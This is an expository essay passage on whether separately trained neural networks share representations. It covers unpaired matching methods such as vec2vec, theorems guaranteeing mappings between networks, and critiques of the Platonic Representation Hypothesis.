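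Putnam would have objected that an appeal to causes is only more theory, since someone could reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. David Lewis replied in 1984 that words must actually stand in the right causal relation to things, and that adding a statement to the theory that they do is not enough. This requirement is easy to apply to networks, because a researcher can present an image of a 0 and record the vector it causes without interpreting any of the network's outputs. She still has to choose, as Davidson's interpreter does, which of the vector's many causes it is about.

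## Mapping two networks without matched inputs

A researcher with one network for bird photographs and another for birdsong recordings may have no paired inputs. If the networks' outputs also have different names, she has no natural labels for training a stitch. She can still compare the networks' two clouds of activation vectors. If the clouds have the same irregular shape, she can try to lay one over the other and see which points coincide.

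### Matching by shape

Suppose each cloud has four points and the six distances within each cloud are all different, as they were for the four inputs on a line. Then only one of the 24 possible matchings preserves every distance, because each pair of points must map to the pair with the same distance. Point a belongs to both a–b and a–c, so it must map to the point shared by the two corresponding pairs. The same reasoning fixes b, c and d.

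The four corners of a square have only two different distances, the side and the diagonal. The first corner can go to any of four places. The opposite corner must then go to the opposite place, but the remaining two can go either way round, so 4 × 2 = 8 matchings fit perfectly. More generally, the number depends on how symmetrical the arrangement is:

| Four points | Matchings that preserve all distances, out of 24 |
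|---|---|
| All six distances different | 1 |
| Kite with two different side lengths | 2 |
| Rectangle that is not a square | 4 |
| Square | 8 |
| All equally far apart (in three dimensions) | 24 |

So a network that places its classes equally far apart gives no clue about which class is which, however well it separates them.

Knowing a few pairs in advance greatly narrows the possible matchings. If we know where one corner of the square goes, two matchings remain, and if we also know where a neighboring corner goes, only one does. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a simulation of word learning by Aho and colleagues, in which a learner had to match two new words with two new images using only their similarities to words and images it could already match. It chose correctly about 80 percent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 percent with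 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In real networks the distances never agree exactly, so the best a researcher can do is look for the matching with the smallest total mismatch. If X_ij and Y_ij are the two tables of distances, she wants the permutation π that minimizes a sum such as

Σᵢⱼ ( X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j) )²

This is called a quadratic assignment problem, and it quickly becomes hard. Ten items have about 3.6 million matchings, which a computer can try one by one, but twenty items have more than 10¹⁸. A related method, Gromov–Wasserstein matching, can also divide a point among several partners.

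### Photographs and words for the same ten classes

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) applied this idea to vision and language networks. They averaged an image network's representations of all the photographs in a class, such as cats or airplanes, to get one point per class. They did the same with a language network and several phrases describing the class. Then they hid which image point belonged to which text point and searched for the matching with the least mismatch.

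With ten classes, a random matching gets 10 percent right on average. Most of the vision networks did better. The best results came from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels or captions. It reached 80 percent with one language network on CIFAR-10, and 100 percent with another on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but different photographs.

In a comparison of search methods on CIFAR-10, the matching with the least mismatch was entirely correct. A faster search removed, on average, about 85 percent of the removable mismatch but paired only 38 percent of the classes correctly. Swapping classes with similar places in the arrangement, as cats and dogs may have, changes the distances very little, so small errors can decide which classes are paired.

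Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets, taken from collections of 100 classes. They matched some sets of up to about 40 classes accurately, but they had picked sets on which the image and text distances agreed especially well, which they could do only by using the correct pairing. The image network CLIP usually did best on these larger sets, and it had been trained on images paired with text.

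In another experiment, an algorithm sorted the CIFAR-10 images into clusters without using labels. The researchers then matched the cluster centers with the class names and gave every image its cluster's name. The best combination of networks labeled 51.1 percent of images correctly. This is impressive for a method that never receives a labeled image, but it does receive the ten names and relies on each of them having a cluster.

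They had motivated the approach with a simpler test, in which the agreement between image and text neighborhoods fell steadily as they shuffled more of the pairs. But they note that this also happens with randomly weighted networks. Perhaps similar scenes tend to produce both similar pixels and similar wording. The test therefore shows that the distances contain information about the correct pairing, but not that the networks learned this information in training.

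Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared people's and language models' judgments of how similar colors are. The data are judgments rather than activations, but the method needs only a table of dissimilarities from each side. The researchers found correspondences between the two structures without specifying in advance which colors matched.

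Such a match is possible only if the colors are unevenly arranged. If twelve hues were equally spaced around a circle, 24 matchings would preserve every distance, and for any two hues, one of those matchings would swap them. The method could not then detect the difference Locke wondered about, in which one person's experience of red and green is the reverse of another's.

Sometimes the shapes agree only roughly. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions. The method matched broad categories but could not match individual items one to one. Distances between categories can be similar on both sides even if distances within a category are not.

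### A million passages on each side

In these experiments, every item on one side had a partner on the other, although the method was not given the pairings. But two large samples can have similar shapes without sharing any items. If we split an encyclopedia's articles at random into two halves, each half will have a dense region for history and a sparser one for knitting, and the distance between those regions will be about the same in both halves.

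Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, relied on this to translate between text-embedding models, which represent a whole passage with a single vector. One model encoded a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of user queries and answers from Wikipedia, and another model encoded a different million. They then used their method, vec2vec, to train a translator in each direction. Each translator converts a vector into an intermediate space common to both models and then into the other model's space.

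Since there is no correct translation to learn from, the training uses four substitutes:

- **Adversarial loss:** other small networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translators learn to make this impossible. The same contest takes place in the intermediate space.
- **Reconstruction loss:** a vector that goes into the intermediate space and back to its own model's space should return unchanged.
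- **Cycle-consistency loss:** a vector translated into the other model's space and back again should also return unchanged.
- **Distance-preserving loss:** the inner products between translated vectors should equal those between the originals.

For one pair of models, translations matched the right partner 91 percent of the time when Jha and colleagues used all four losses. The rate fell to zero, to the nearest percent, when they dropped any one of the distance-preserving loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the adversarial loss in the intermediate space.

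Even all four together cannot identify the right translator if the clouds are symmetric. If both clouds were squares centered on the origin, a translator that rotated the square a quarter turn would satisfy all four. The translated corners would look genuine, the reverse turn would bring them back, and the inner products would not change. The method can succeed only because real clouds of text vectors are irregular.

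To test the translators, Jha and colleagues encoded new passages with both models and checked how often a translated vector was closer to the right partner than to any other. There were 8,192 candidates for Natural Questions and for medical records, and 800 for tweets. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in percent. Three of the five models (GTE, Stella and E5) are built on the same earlier model, BERT, so their results are separate:

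| Test passages | Other pairs, translated | BERT pairs, translated | BERT pairs, left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82–100 | 99–100 | 99–100 |
| Tweets | 53–100 | 91–100 | 89–100 |
| Medical records | 1–60 | 46–100 | 59–100 |

The BERT results are weak evidence for vec2vec, because the vectors nearly always matched without translation. On medical records, translation sometimes made the matching worse. The other pairs are much better evidence, since their vectors almost never matched without translation.

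On medical records, though, these pairs did poorly. GTR and E5 reached only 1 percent in each direction. That is about 80 times better than guessing, so some of the arrangement carried over, but far too little to identify a record. Jha and colleagues also used the translated vectors to infer which diseases a record mentioned. For pairs outside the BERT group, the ten best guesses included a correct disease for 9 to 36 percent of records, compared with at least 76 percent when one model encoded both the records and the disease names. They consider the method robust to unfamiliar text, noting that few of the disease names had occurred in training. The results on tweets support this view, but those on medical records suggest that the translators depend heavily on the kind of text they were trained on.

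Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained translators between two unrelated models from 15 starting points, only three reached an 80 percent success rate within the time allowed. For the main results, they kept the best of several runs. Measuring the success rate requires texts encoded by both models, so someone without such pairs would need another way to recognize a good run.

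### A rotation may be enough

The translators in vec2vec are nonlinear, which raises the question of whether they found a common structure or created one. A much simpler method answers most of this worry. In *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), the map is linear and close to a rotation, and it comes from the following steps:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters.
2. Match the clusters of one model to those of the other by the similarities between their centers, which is the quadratic assignment problem again.
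3. Describe every passage by its similarity to each of the matched centers. These descriptions are comparable across models, although the vectors are not.
4. Pair each passage with the average of the 50 passages on the other side that have the most similar descriptions.
5. Find the rotation that best fits these makeshift pairs.
6. Apply the rotation, form new pairs from the vectors that are now closest together, and repeat.

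A single attempt at clustering and matching often goes wrong, so Dar repeats steps 1 to 3 thirty times and combines the descriptions. With about 26,000 passages per model, again with none shared between the models, the method found the right partner in 96 to 100 percent of cases. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on graphics hardware. For one pair of models, the method needed 30 clusters to work well, and even then occasional runs reached only about 90 percent.

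A map that is nearly a rotation barely changes the distances between points, so it can't make two differently arranged sets of points match, as a lookup table can. Dar's result is therefore good evidence that these models arrange passages from Natural Questions in similar ways. But he repeated only the main experiment of Jha and colleagues, so his result doesn't show whether the models also arrange medical records similarly.

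Using clusters was important. Jha and colleagues had also tried to match individual passages, using several methods, including Gromov–Wasserstein. They gave these methods an advantage by using the same 8,192 passages on both sides, but the methods found almost no correct partners outside the BERT group. A cluster of passages about medicine is more stable than any one passage, and twenty clusters are easier to match than thousands of passages.

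Rotations may also map between brains' representations. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) learned a separate space for each person from brain scans made while they viewed natural images, then found rotations between these spaces without pairing people's responses. Combining the rotations into one common space improved the matching further, which suggests that they are consistent with one another. The study limits its conclusion to the kind of visual data it tested, and its subjects were all humans viewing the same type of image.

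### What the two sides still share

These methods can do without paired inputs, one of the four candidates for a shared object, but they rely on other candidates. Schnaus and colleagues gave both sides the same list of classes. Jha and colleagues gave both models text in the same language, from the same source. Their conjecture, the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is explicitly about networks with the same training objective and the same modality (type of input).

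With CLIP, which can encode text but also learned from images, the success rates ranged from 0 to 72 percent. When captions from a text-only model were translated into CLIP's space and used to search 5,000 images, the right image was among the first 16 for 23 percent of captions, compared with 75 percent for captions that CLIP had encoded itself. The 23 percent is far above chance, but the link between text and images came from CLIP's training on image-text pairs.

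A common source matters because the methods compare how often things occur as well as how they are arranged. Suppose 70 percent of one model's passages are about sports and 30 percent about medicine, while for the other model the proportions are reversed. If each topic forms a single tight cluster, the only distance between clusters is the same whichever way we match them. The adversarial loss would then favor the wrong matching, because translating sports as medicine reproduces the other model's proportions. With many topics, the distances would help prevent this, but it isn't clear how far the two sources could differ before the method failed. In the published experiments, the training passages for both models came from Natural Questions.

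Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec rely on a shared data distribution instead of paired inputs. Training will produce some mapping between any two sets of embeddings, even if they share no distribution, but the researcher would then have no reason to think that the mapping joins passages with the same meaning. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a good deal of structure, and suggest that some of it may come from even broader conditions, since all the data come from human activity on Earth.

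### Digits from pictures of clothes

Smith and colleagues tried an unpaired mapping where the two sides had different subject matter. They used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and then restore it. The encoder reduces an image to 128 numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. One autoencoder had learned pictures of clothing, and the other had learned handwritten digits. They placed a stitch between the clothing encoder and the digit decoder and trained it as follows:

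1. Encode a batch of clothing pictures and pass the results through the stitch.
2. Encode a batch of digits with the digit encoder.
3. Pair each stitched clothing vector with one digit vector so that the sum of the distances is as small as possible.
4. Adjust the stitch to bring the paired vectors closer together, and repeat with new batches.

The stitched network turned new pictures of clothes into images that looked like handwritten digits, although the method used no pairing of garments with digits. The same method also worked with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. When Smith and colleagues instead paired classes by hand, for example bags with 0 and coats with 1, the digits were blurrier. They suggest this is because they paired images within each class at random, so the stitch learned something like an average digit.

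They judged these results by eye and reported no score. The images show that the stitch moved clothing vectors into the region that the decoder can use, but not that it kept their arrangement. Training did not require it to, because step 3 uses only distances between stitched vectors and digit vectors, never distances within the clothing space. The method therefore resembles vec2vec with only its adversarial loss and is a weaker test of shared structure.

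A stricter method would not entirely remove the problem. Ten kinds of clothing can also be matched to ten digits in about 3.6 million ways, and at least one of these matchings has the smallest mismatch. If only one does, a thorough search will find it every time, but that consistency does not make the matching correct. As with Quine's proxy functions, preserving the structure does not by itself determine which items correspond.

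Jha and colleagues could check the translation between text models by encoding the same new passages with both models. A researcher with photographs of birds and recordings of their songs could run a similar check by holding out a few birds that have both a photograph and a recording. This check isn't possible with clothes and digits, because nothing about coats makes 1 the right digit for them.

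## What must be shared for a mapping to be guaranteed

Mathematicians can start from what two systems have in common and prove that a mapping between them must exist, rather than fitting a mapping and then asking what its success shows. They have to state the premises of such a proof, so anyone can check whether those premises involve inputs, labels, data or the world.

### Equal predictions

Many networks produce their answers in the same way. They turn an input x into an activation vector f(x) of M numbers, and they have a learned vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is then

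p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) )

where the dot stands for the inner product and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In an image classifier, f(x) is the last hidden layer and g(y) holds the final weights for class y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token.

Suppose two networks of this kind give every output the same probability on every input. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that an invertible linear map then connects their last hidden layers, provided that the outputs are diverse enough. The proof is short:

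1. Pick two outputs, such as "wolf" and "dog". Since the networks agree on both probabilities, they agree on the ratio of the two.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio. The sums cancel, which leaves (g(wolf) − g(dog))·f(x) = (g′(wolf) − g′(dog))·f′(x), where f′ and g′ belong to the second network.
3. Do the same for M pairs of outputs, and make the difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input.
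4. If L and L′ have inverses, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), which is an invertible linear map.

The diversity condition is that M pairs exist for which both matrices have inverses. This takes at least M + 1 outputs.

For example, let both networks have two units and three outputs. In the first, the vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in the second they are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The formula gives f′ = (f₁ − f₂/2, f₂/2). A photograph with activations (2, 4) in the first network must therefore have activations (0, 2) in the second, and both networks give "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" scores of 0, 2 and 4.

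A researcher could calculate this map from the final weights alone, without running either network on a photograph. She would only need to know which outputs of the two networks correspond. But the theorem presupposes shared inputs as well as shared labels, because its premise is that the networks agree on every input. The theorem doesn't involve the training data or anything the photographs depict. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that this is unusual. Identifiability theory, the study of what a model's predictions determine about its internal representations, normally relates a learned representation to the true variables behind the data, whereas the theorem relates two learned representations to each other.

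The guarantee fails when there are too few outputs. Take two networks with two units each that only distinguish wolves from dogs, and let g(wolf) − g(dog) be (1, 0) in both. Their probabilities depend only on the first unit, so the second could track fur length in one network and be noise in the other without changing the predictions. Ordinary classifiers can have the same problem. A ResNet-50 has more units in its last layer than ImageNet has classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. GPT-2, by contrast, has about 50,000 possible output tokens, far more than the units in its last layer.

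Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare how four sizes of GPT-2 represent about 2,000 sentences. The models' last hidden layers were much more similar to each other than three earlier layers were, which fits the theorem, since the theorem covers only the last hidden layer. However, the four models have layers of different widths and make different predictions, so they don't satisfy the theorem's premises.

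### Nearly equal predictions

Trained networks never agree exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, therefore asked whether nearly equal predictions are enough for nearly linear relations. They measured the difference between two networks' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

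Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) )

where the sum runs over the outputs. It is zero only if the predictions are the same. They proved that however small the divergence is, the representations can still be far from linearly related.

The proof uses a pair of networks. In the first, every output vector g(y) has the same length ρ, and each input's activation vector is closest in direction to the output vector for its correct output. The second network assigns the same output vectors to the outputs in a different order and rearranges its activation vectors to match. Wolves might lie between dogs and foxes in one network and between teapots and trucks in the other. For some orders, no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. As ρ increases, both networks become more certain of the same answers, so their predictions converge, but their activations do not change.

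As Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

Exact agreement guarantees much more because the proof relies on the logarithms of probability ratios. Suppose that, for a photograph of a wolf, one network gives "teapot" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This difference barely affects the divergence, but the logarithms differ by about 6.9. The linear map therefore depends on how the networks rank answers to which both give almost no probability.

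It follows that two classifiers can come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data without their representations being linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues also tested this on real networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with a final layer of only two units. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform about equally well with different representations. However, their predictions also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, more than in any of the simulated pairs.

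A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities and is small only if the differences between them, suitably scaled, hardly vary across inputs and outputs. Under some further conditions, if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the representation. With two units, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. With 768 units, as in the smallest GPT-2, ε would have to be below 0.00065. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, but the bound is so far too loose to be of much practical use.

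### Natural latents

The theorem about equal predictions depends on the formula that turns activations into probabilities. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) does not rely on such a formula. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their models give every combination of observations the same probability, but each model also contains a hidden variable, or latent, and Alice's may be quite different from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to Quine, who pointed out that models with the same predictions can have different internal structures. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob has chosen.

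The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the value of the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the variable accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the value of the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets them. We can measure it in any reasonably large part of the container, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one part gives almost no information about their motion in a distant part.

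If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. The proof starts from redundancy, which lets us calculate Alice's variable from either X₁ or X₂ with the same result. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so the two results are independent too. But the results are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if they don't vary. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows just one value of Alice's. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

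The theorem also has an approximate form, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. The coin is tossed 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Suppose Bob's variable is the bias. The tosses are all independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Alice's variable is whether most tosses in the first batch were heads. She can usually work this out from the second batch too, unless the bias is close to one half. On average, after seeing the second batch, she is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her variable. The theorem then guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful version of the proof halves this figure.

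Bob can't recover the bias from Alice's majority, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that he can, because the majority doesn't satisfy the mediation condition. Even if we know that most tosses in the first batch were heads, the exact number of heads still helps to predict the second batch. The bias is a better candidate for a natural latent. Each batch typically gives an estimate of the bias accurate to within about 0.03, so the two estimates nearly agree.

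This changes if each batch is a single toss. The bias still satisfies mediation, but nobody can recover it from one toss. Alice, who now uses the bias as her variable, predicts two heads with probability 1/3, two tails with probability 1/3, and each mixed result with probability 1/6. Bob can make the same predictions without a concept of bias. His hidden variable is the result of the first toss, which is heads half the time, and he expects the second toss to match it two times out of three. His variable satisfies mediation because once we know it, X₁ gives no further information about the second toss. But no function can recover the coin's bias from the result of that one toss.

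Bob can always use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every choice he might make, she needs a variable that X₁ alone determines and X₂ alone also determines, which is the redundancy condition. So, among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents come with the guarantee.

The result applies fairly directly to networks. Suppose a network receives X₁ and predicts X₂ as well as X₁ allows. Its activations at any layer then satisfy mediation, since they must preserve everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂. If two such networks have different designs, any natural latent of X₁ and X₂ must still be a function of each network's activations.

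This guarantee may be weak. Sutter and colleagues showed that even a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, so its activations determine anything that can be calculated from the input, whether or not it is a natural latent. The theorem adds something only for representations that discard much of their input, and the function it guarantees can be as complicated as a lookup table. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity for passing on information tend to represent natural latents, but they have not proved this. They also acknowledge that Alice and Bob would still have to find out which of their words stand for which natural latents.

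### The same events in pictures and words

Alice and Bob have the same observables, but an image network and a text network do not. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives an idealized argument that covers this case. It assumes that the world is a sequence of discrete events and that each kind of observation, such as a photograph or a sentence, is a one-to-one function of those events. The same event always produces the same photograph, and different events produce different photographs.

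The argument is about how strongly events occur together, which one can measure by their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

Here P(a, b) is the probability that two observations from nearby moments are a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. The PMI is zero if a and b occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. Suppose dogs make up 10 percent of all observations and leashes another 10 percent. By chance, 1 percent of nearby pairs would be a dog and a leash. If the true figure is 4 percent, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

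The proof takes three steps:

1. A one-to-one observation only gives each event a new name. Photographs therefore occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do sentences, so both have the same table of PMI values.
2. In contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations from nearby moments from pairs drawn at random. It scores each pair by the inner product f(a)·f(b). By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is PMI(a, b) plus a constant.
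3. After perfect training, the image network and the text network therefore have the same table of inner products, except for a constant. The constant cancels when we calculate distances, so both networks place the events at the same distances from one another. For layers of equal width, a rotation and a shift then carry one arrangement onto the other.

The networks need no paired inputs during training, and the result is the kind of agreement vec2vec relies on. But this agreement captures only part of what can be known about the events. The table contains only pairs and is symmetrical, so it does not record whether lightning comes before or after thunder.

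The second step also assumes that some set of vectors has the required inner products. Huh and colleagues prove this for a world that is smooth enough, but their proof requires, among other things, that no two different events occur together more often than chance. Dogs and leashes already violate this requirement. The paper presents its condition as one example of a sufficient condition, so the argument may hold in other worlds too.

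"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests its argument on real data by comparing arrangements of colors. One arrangement came from how often colors appear within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and the others came from language models' representations of 20 color words. All of them resembled a standard map of how people perceive color. This is encouraging, but nearby pixels and nearby words are different kinds of co-occurrence, so the comparison does not reproduce the idealized case, in which the same events are observed in two ways.

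### Do pictures and texts record the same events?

Real observations lose information. Suppose a camera distinguishes black dogs from white ones, while the text says "dog" for both. Each kind of dog makes up 10 percent of the events, as do leashes. Black dogs appear with leashes in 4 percent of nearby pairs and white dogs in 0.5 percent:

| Pair | Share expected by chance | Actual share | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
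| Black dog and leash, in photographs | 1% | 4% | 1.39 |
| White dog and leash, in photographs | 1% | 0.5% | −0.69 |
| Dog and leash, in text | 2% | 4.5% | 0.81 |

The text network can learn only the last value, which isn't enough to reconstruct the other two. Huh and colleagues concede that their argument strictly holds only if observations lose no information and involve no randomness. Otherwise, they suggest, two networks' representations will align only to the extent that their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, the representations of image and text networks did become more similar when the captions were longer and more detailed.

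Ramidi and Scharp object that much of what people write and draw is not an observation. There are no dragons to observe, and words such as "the" and "if" do not seem to stand for anything in the world. Yet a language model trained on English will place "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", and one trained on Portuguese will do the same with the corresponding words. Something other than dragons must have caused this similarity.

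Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be anything that indexes observations, even if it has no physical meaning. An English passage about a dragon and its Portuguese translation could then count as two observations of one event. The mathematical argument still works in such cases, but it no longer assumes a shared world. It assumes only that the items in two collections correspond one to one, and that matching pairs of items occur together equally often in both. This is unrealistic for ordinary collections of pictures and text, where a word like "if" has no corresponding photograph.

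### Agreement in prediction or a common world

The premises and conclusions differ as follows:

| Result | What must agree | Further premises | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear identifiability | Probability of every output for every input | Same formula for the output; more outputs than units, with diverse vectors | Invertible linear map between last hidden layers |
| Natural latents | Probability of every combination of observations | Bob's variable satisfies mediation; Alice's is a natural latent | Some function from Bob's variable to Alice's |
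| Co-occurrence argument | Table of PMI values | Perfect contrastive training; vectors with the required inner products exist | Rotation and shift |

Linear identifiability and natural latents require only that the systems agree in their predictions and that each meets certain conditions on how it is built. Wentworth and Lorell's proof doesn't require a shared environment, although they describe Alice and Bob as learning about one. Even if there had never been a coin and someone had invented the records of its tosses, Alice and Bob could still agree on their predictions, and the translation would still exist. Of the four candidates for a shared object, linear identifiability requires shared inputs and labels. Natural latents require a shared distribution over the observables, at least as the agents see it, and a shared way of dividing the observables into parts.

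Huh and colleagues posit a common world, at least when they treat events as states of it. The proof uses this world only in the first step, to explain why photographs and sentences have the same PMI table. If the tables matched for some other reason, the rest of the proof would still hold.

Finding a linear map between two networks' representations doesn't commit a researcher to a common world, because linear identifiability guarantees such a map without requiring a common hidden source from which all observations come. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) holds that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume such a source. Researchers who use these methods may have one in mind.

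Other models do build a shared structure into their premises. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, observe that researchers have not agreed on what networks' representations are converging to, and propose a list of attributes. They write a network's representation of an object X as

f(X) = A( Z(X) ⊙ M(X) ) + η

where Z(X) contains a 1 for each attribute the object has and a 0 for every other attribute. This list is the same for all networks. The strengths M(X), the directions in A and the noise η may vary from network to network, and the symbol ⊙ means that each attribute is multiplied by its strength.

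Bangachev and colleagues prove that if each object has few attributes, the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, then objects with enough attributes in common lie close together in every such network. The distances between unrelated objects may still differ between networks, so the result guarantees similar neighborhoods but not that a rotation maps one network's representations onto another's. A network that ignored some of the attributes would violate the premise. The premise is also stronger than agreement in prediction, since it requires a single correct list of attributes, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often produce different lists.

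## Whether agreement between networks is evidence of a common world

If a common world can make networks' representations agree, one might also reason in the other direction, from the agreement to the world. Philosophers call this an inference to a common cause. For neural networks it runs as follows:

1. Networks that learned separately arrange their inputs in similar ways.
2. They agree more than they would by chance.
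3. Shared training data, similar designs and similar training objectives do not explain the agreement.
4. So the networks are probably tracking the same reality.

Hardly anyone doubts that photographs and texts come from one world. If the argument is right, networks have learned how this world is organized, not just how people photograph and write about it.

### The Platonic hypothesis in 2024

The best-known version of this argument is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues. In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. Huh and colleagues compared training data to the shadows and suggested that networks are recovering the world outside the cave. They related this idea to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories get closer to the truth.

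Their first evidence came from 78 vision networks with different designs, objectives and training data. The networks that could do more tasks from a standard set had internal representations more similar to one another.

The second compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the ten closest pictures in the vision network and the ten captions closest to its own in the language model. The score, called mutual nearest neighbors, is the average share of the ten that match. Unrelated networks would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

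Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbors in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain. They also reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

They suggested three reasons why networks might converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Ramidi and Scharp point out that these reasons explain why agreement would grow, but not why there is any at all. The reasons also don't require the tasks to be about anything real. They would apply equally to networks that learned to play many games set in the same invented universe.

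### Agreement that comes from width and depth

Gröger and colleagues tested the second premise. To find out how high a score can be by chance, they keep one network's activations fixed and shuffle the rows of the other's, so that each picture is compared with the wrong caption. They do this many times and take as a threshold the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. If s is the actual score, τ the threshold and 1 the highest possible score, the calibrated score is

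max( 0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ) )

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. The correction can reverse a ranking. For example, a wide network that scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 gets a calibrated score of 0.17, while a narrower network that scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.31.

Width matters because measures such as CKA and canonical correlations give unrelated activations higher scores when there are many dimensions and few inputs. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated from the 2024 study, the widest layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Mutual nearest neighbors hardly has this problem, since its chance level depends on the number of neighbors and inputs but not on the layer's width.

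Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs of layers. If each pair had a 5 percent chance of exceeding its threshold, about 38 pairs would exceed it on average even if the networks had nothing in common. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and so more opportunities for chance matches, and more capable networks are often deeper and wider.

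Correcting each pair of layers separately does not solve this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all the layers, find the best match, and repeat with new shuffles. They then compare the actual best match with the best matches from the shuffles.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of one vision network and one language model, using the same number of pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability:

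| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

These correlations measure whether agreement grows with capability, not how much agreement there is. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the growth in global similarity largely disappears. That conclusion may be a little strong for a correlation of 0.45, but much of the original trend evidently came from the size of the networks.

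After the correction, the growth in shared neighbors remained, but a version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement. The networks therefore seem to share which items are neighbors but not how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighborhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighborhoods, but not the other way round.

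The shuffling test rules out only one rival explanation, that the agreement doesn't depend on which caption goes with which picture. Suppose the vision network responds to brightness and the language model to place names, and outdoor pictures are brighter and have more place names in their captions. The two networks would then agree, and their agreement would pass the test because shuffling the captions would destroy it. The agreement would come from something the pictures and captions have in common, but it would be poor evidence that either network had learned much about the world.

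### More pictures, closer neighbors

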